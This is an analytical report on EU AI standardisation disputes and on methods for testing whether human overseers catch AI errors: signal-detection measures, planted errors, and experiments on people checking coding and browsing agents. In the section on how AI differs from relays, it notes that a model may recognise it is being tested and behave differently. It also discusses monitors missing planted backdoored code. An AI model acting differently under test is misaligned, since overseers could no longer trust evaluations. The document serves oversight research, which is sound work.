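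The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. Releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It pointed to several public controls:

- Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21.
- Any interested party can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.
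- The Commission assesses each standard before citing it.
- Member states and the European Parliament can formally object after citation.

This is a reasonable answer on access to documents but a less convincing defence of the process. By the time a standard has legal effect, the committee has already chosen its criteria, and the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The public enquiry comes earlier, but commenters see only the resulting text, not which alternatives the experts rejected or whose interests they represented.

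The Commission also disputed the claim of industry dominance. It cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and the results may not be fully representative. If the 49 who did not answer all came from industry, these groups' share could be as low as 38% (74 of 195). Headcount is also a weak measure of influence, because a company may be able to pay someone to attend every meeting.

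Outsiders cannot easily check the survey. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants who pass on unofficial information may not reveal their source's identity or affiliation without consent. The code probably helps experts speak freely, but it does not explain why CEN and CENELEC could not publish a list of members and their employers.

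Trade unions and civil society groups take part in the committee's work, in some cases in leading roles. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, which it proposed together with Small Business Standards, a group for smaller firms. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality network Equinet also take part. The EU gives ETUC about €366,000 a year on average and ANEC about €1.37 million, but this covers all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

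ETUC's *STAND Newsletter August 2025* (2025) accepts that standard-setting is "an activity primarily for business and by business", but insists that other groups must be able to take part when a standard affects them. The Commission similarly argues that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This argument is strong for the clauses on override functions or safe states, where an engineer will know things that a union official does not. It is weaker for a limit on residual risk, because someone can know how a system fails without knowing how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

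If the standard left out such a limit, each provider, rather than elected politicians, would choose its own, probably with less outside scrutiny than a committee draft receives. Critics who want committees to settle fewer rights questions therefore need someone else to settle them. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which would make a public body responsible. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

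Members of JTC 21 have also disagreed about speed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut that lets a draft skip the formal vote if its public enquiry succeeds. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC call the shortcut exceptional and temporary, and say the enquiry remains open to everyone. The failed enquiry on quality management partly supports them, because it showed that national bodies will vote against a draft they consider unready. But if the shortcut applies to Part 3 and the draft passes, a valid objection to its test for automation bias might not change the published standard until a later edition. Until then, a provider could rely on the weaker test if the Commission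 had cited the standard.

The European Ombudsman (2026) ended the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration by the Commission. This outcome leaves open whether private committees are the right bodies to make these choices.

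## How human oversight of AI can be tested

The European draft on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, so providers may eventually have to show test results to an assessor. Langer and colleagues contrast two kinds of test, checklists and experiments, which would produce very different results. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers count how often they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The experiment is much more informative, but its result may not apply to another system or workplace.

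### What each method would accept as evidence

The difference is clearest when both methods are applied to the same duties.

| Duty | Evidence for a checklist | Evidence from a performance test | What the checklist could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop button exists | A working button and a page in the manual | Overseers stop the system in time after a fault they did not expect | Nobody recognises when to press it |
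| The overseer understands the system's limits | A training certificate | Overseers can tell which sample cases the system is likely to get wrong | They attended the course but cannot apply it |
| The overseer resists automation bias | A signed statement that someone has explained the tendency | Overseers keep to a correct judgement when the system gives a wrong answer | They still approve almost everything |

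The checklist is enough to verify that the button exists, and a short functional test can confirm that it works. For the other two duties, the checklist only shows that someone has told the overseer something. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a signed statement about automation bias counts as a clear result, so evaluators following this rule might never run an experiment where it is most needed.

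*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. If an overseer starts with 40 correct judgements, sees a wrong output each time and switches in six cases, the rate is 15%. An assessor could compare that rate with a limit. However, the test has overseers form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, while many overseers see the answer first in their actual work. The measure also does not cover problems that overseers miss because the system raised no alarm.

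Some duties also lack a right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Even with an agreed definition, an overseer who sees one rejected job application at a time may be unable to notice that the system rejects one group too often. A test of individual cases would not reveal this either.

### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat an overseer's job as signal detection, a theory that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The overseer either rejects or accepts each output, so there are four possible results:

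- a hit, when the overseer rejects a bad output
- a miss, when the overseer accepts a bad output
- a false alarm, when the overseer rejects a good output
- a correct acceptance, when the overseer accepts a good output.

A reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on hits without looking at a single output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting false alarms as well. It gives the standard formulas for separating an overseer's ability from their general suspicion, where *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

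*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The sensitivity, *d′*, is higher if the overseer is better at telling good outputs from bad ones. The criterion, *c*, is positive for an overseer who is reluctant to reject outputs and negative for one who rejects them readily.

| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
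| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 (after a standard correction) | Strongly negative |
| Suspicious | 99% | 58% | 2.12 | −1.26 |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The suspicious overseer's percentages come from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check other AI. The careful overseer is hypothetical. The two overseers are equally good at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, but a test that counted only the errors they caught would give them very different scores. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether a reviewer who rejects a faulty output correctly identifies the fault, which helps reveal reviewers who are right by accident.

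Which overseer is better depends on the stakes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. The careful overseer misses 20 of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 990 good ones. The suspicious overseer misses only one, but wrongly rejects 5,742. For each extra bad output caught, the suspicious overseer raises about 250 more false alarms. That trade-off might be worthwhile if a bad output could kill someone and a second check takes a minute, but not if each false alarm delays a benefit payment by a month. A standard that set a minimum hit rate but no maximum false-alarm rate would favour the suspicious overseer in both cases.

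An overseer can also work out how suspicious to be. The evidence should favour "bad" over "good" by at least this ratio before the overseer rejects an output:

β* = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [(*V*ₐ + *C*ₓ) / (*V*ₕ + *C*ₘ)]

*V*ₐ and *V*ₕ are the values of a correct acceptance and a hit, and *C*ₓ and *C*ₘ are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If these balance, the second fraction is 1 and β* depends only on how often outputs are bad. It is 1 when half the outputs are bad and 99 when one in a hundred is, so a sensible overseer needs much stronger evidence to reject an output when errors are rare. Some increase in misses is therefore a reasonable response to rarer errors rather than carelessness.

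### How many planted errors a test needs

An auditor can test hits by planting known errors among ordinary outputs. An overseer with a catch rate of *p* catches all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. As in the failure-free tests of software, 95% confidence requires this to be at most 0.05, so:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

| Catch rate to show | Catches in a row | Planted errors if the test allows one miss | Total outputs if 1% are planted errors, with no misses | Review time at two minutes each |
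|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 | 97 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 | 997 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 299,500 | 9,983 hours |

It is therefore practical to test whether one person catches 90% of errors, but usually not 99.9%. A company could pool several overseers' results, but it would learn only their average, which could hide one person who misses most errors. The auditor also needs to include good outputs in the test to measure false alarms. Twenty-nine correct acceptances in a row would show, with the same confidence, that an overseer wrongly rejects fewer than 10% of good outputs.

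A short test often fails competent overseers. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The company will want to let that person try again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Someone who catches exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt and a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten. An auditor therefore has to see every attempt, and the number of planted errors and permitted misses should be fixed in advance.

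Auditors need to plant errors because natural ones may be too rare to test an overseer. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, an overseer would have to review about three million outputs to encounter 299 errors. The auditor would also struggle to count the errors the overseer missed, because they may go undiscovered until they harm someone, or forever.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The quickest test would be a short session with a large share of planted errors, but this can overstate how well the overseer catches errors when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

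Trained professionals have the same problem. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer was still present in only about 1% of the images. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing they were in a study.

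| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
| *d′* | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows apply the formulas above to the published percentages. They suggest that the radiologists were less willing to flag a case in normal work than in the test session, and perhaps less able to tell cancers from other cases, though the samples are small. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. An auditor who relied on the session alone would have concluded that the radiologists caught 88% of cancers, when they caught 70% in normal work.

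The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But Evans and colleagues reasonably point out that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in normal work.

The frequency of each kind of error matters too. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person who regularly catches wrong dates in an AI's output may therefore still miss an invented court case if inventions like that are rare, even when errors overall are fairly common.

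Some missed errors are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty response. This is a good reason to let overseers reverse an approval shortly after giving it, though this option helps less when they never noticed the error.

### How well people oversee AI

Governments began requiring human oversight of algorithms before there was much evidence that it worked. Ben Green argued in a 2021 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that people generally could not perform the oversight these policies required. In an earlier experiment, Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make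 people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Newer experiments show that people both accept incorrect AI advice and reject correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Rates of automation bias were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Training that only warns people about trusting AI too much could therefore lead them to reject correct advice more often.

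Software agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, which gives overseers more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a "silent" defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

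The programmers readily noticed code that failed the check, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor would therefore learn very little by asking overseers whether they are confident.

Other results from the experiment are useful for anyone who has to choose overseers or design a test:

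- **Skill.** Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that overseers need to know the subject as well as the tool.
- **Choice of error.** Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so whoever chooses the planted errors can largely decide whether an overseer passes.
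- **Feedback.** The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain part of this.
- **Observable activity.** Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show who would find a defect. People who found one spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, so counting clicks could reward the wrong behaviour.

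Better interfaces do not automatically solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, with 12 employees of a large technology company, ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended in a wrong answer. One participant's pizza order included unwanted garlic puffs and fries, and the participant believed a log that recorded three added items when the agent had added two.

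The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a provider that measured only speed or user satisfaction would probably have called the interface a success.

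There is also evidence that oversight helps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) cites cases where operators caught automated errors. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts graded 280 runs of AI-assisted social science without knowing which setup had produced each one. The paper concludes that human oversight makes such work reliable.

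That study counted it as a success when the overseer stopped a flawed project. This is fair if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but an overseer who stopped every project would also achieve that. Judging the overseer also requires knowing how many sound projects they stopped.

Most of these experiments took place in artificial conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research has only begun to examine how people oversee AI in their real jobs. Laboratory participants have no backlog and no manager asking for faster approvals, but they have less reason to care about the result. The measured rates are therefore a poor guide to what a particular hospital or benefits office would achieve. This is a good reason to test overseers where they work.

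### How AI differs from a valve or a relay

A relay changes little after it passes a test, apart from wear, but a provider can update an AI model overnight. The new version may make fewer errors, but of kinds that overseers have not learned to recognise. The earlier test result would then show how well people supervised the old version, not the one in use.

A valve can fail in a few ways, such as sticking open or leaking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list everything an agent might do or every way it might fail, because agents are meant to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. An auditor who tests overseers by planting errors can plant only those someone has thought of, so a high score does not show how the overseers would handle errors nobody anticipated.

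Speed also matters, since an agent may do a lot of damage before its overseer has finished reading about the first step. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the full delay from an agent's action to the repair. Suppose an AI monitor flags an action after five seconds, a person reviews it ten minutes later and the repair takes another five minutes. An agent that acts once a second would take about 905 more actions in that time. Unless the flag automatically pauses the agent, even a perfectly accurate reviewer would be too late to prevent many of them.

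Unlike a relay, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Retesting after changes

The obvious response to changing models is to repeat the test after each update. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on an expert seminar, also calls for organisations to keep updating how they design oversight. But nobody has established how often to retest, or how much the model or the staff must change before a retest is needed.

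The evidence for retesting is indirect but fairly strong. Programmers' success with silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so an update that changes the typical error could greatly change the catch rate. A provider could reduce the amount of retesting by first checking whether the new version makes different kinds of error, then retesting people only on those. These checks could miss new errors, so it would be sensible to also retest people at least once a year, whatever the checks find.

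### Drills in live use

Special test sessions can make people seem better at catching errors than they usually are, and planting errors in everyday work avoids much of this problem. Many countries already require something similar at airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts fictitious guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a drill. If a screener's monthly score falls below a set standard, they must take remedial training. This is close to an auditable requirement for human attention, because it sets a standard, keeps a record of scores and specifies what happens when someone falls short.

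Drills may also improve performance. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker and colleagues found that people detected more rare targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones and gave feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. But further experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Drilling bank staff on wrong account numbers would therefore probably not make them better at spotting forged identity documents.

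Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only bursts of common targets with feedback worked. False alarms also rose. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people read each image. The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. In the coding experiment, programmers found 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks were not identical.

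A live drill needs its own safeguards. Evans and colleagues gave their planted patients fictitious names and blocked the results from official records. An office that planted a wrongful refusal among real benefit claims would likewise have to make sure that no letter went out. If drills improve attention, the measured catch rate applies only while they continue, so a company that passes a test with drills should keep running them afterward.

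*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes testing oversight at AI developers by planting flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, among AI agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This tests monitors and reviewers together, but the wording of the measure is ambiguous. Suppose monitors flag 180 of 200 planted flaws, reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 of those, and people find two of the 20 that the monitors missed. Read literally, the measure counts only the 18 flaws that neither monitors nor people caught, which is 9%. Including the 30 that monitors flagged but reviewers dismissed gives 48, or 24%. Unless the definition is settled first, two auditors could report different figures from the same data.

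### Limits on workload

A maximum workload would be easy to audit, since the AI system can log how many cases each overseer handles, but choosing the maximum is difficult. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets. They found that people's attention drifted before they missed rare targets. This supports breaks and shorter shifts, but it does not show how long a shift should be.

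A minimum time per case could simply make overseers wait before they click "approve". Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the methods that failed to help Wolfe's participants. The coding experiment is also an uncertain basis for choosing a minimum, because its time difference may be partly a result of success. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, which works out to about 39 and 72 tasks in a seven-hour day. But those who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it.

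A company could instead use drills to set its own limit. It could plant errors on quiet and busy days, compare the catch and false-alarm rates, and reduce the workload if performance fell below the required level. With 29 planted errors in each condition, the comparison would detect only a large difference, but the company could base the limit on what overseers catch in that workplace.
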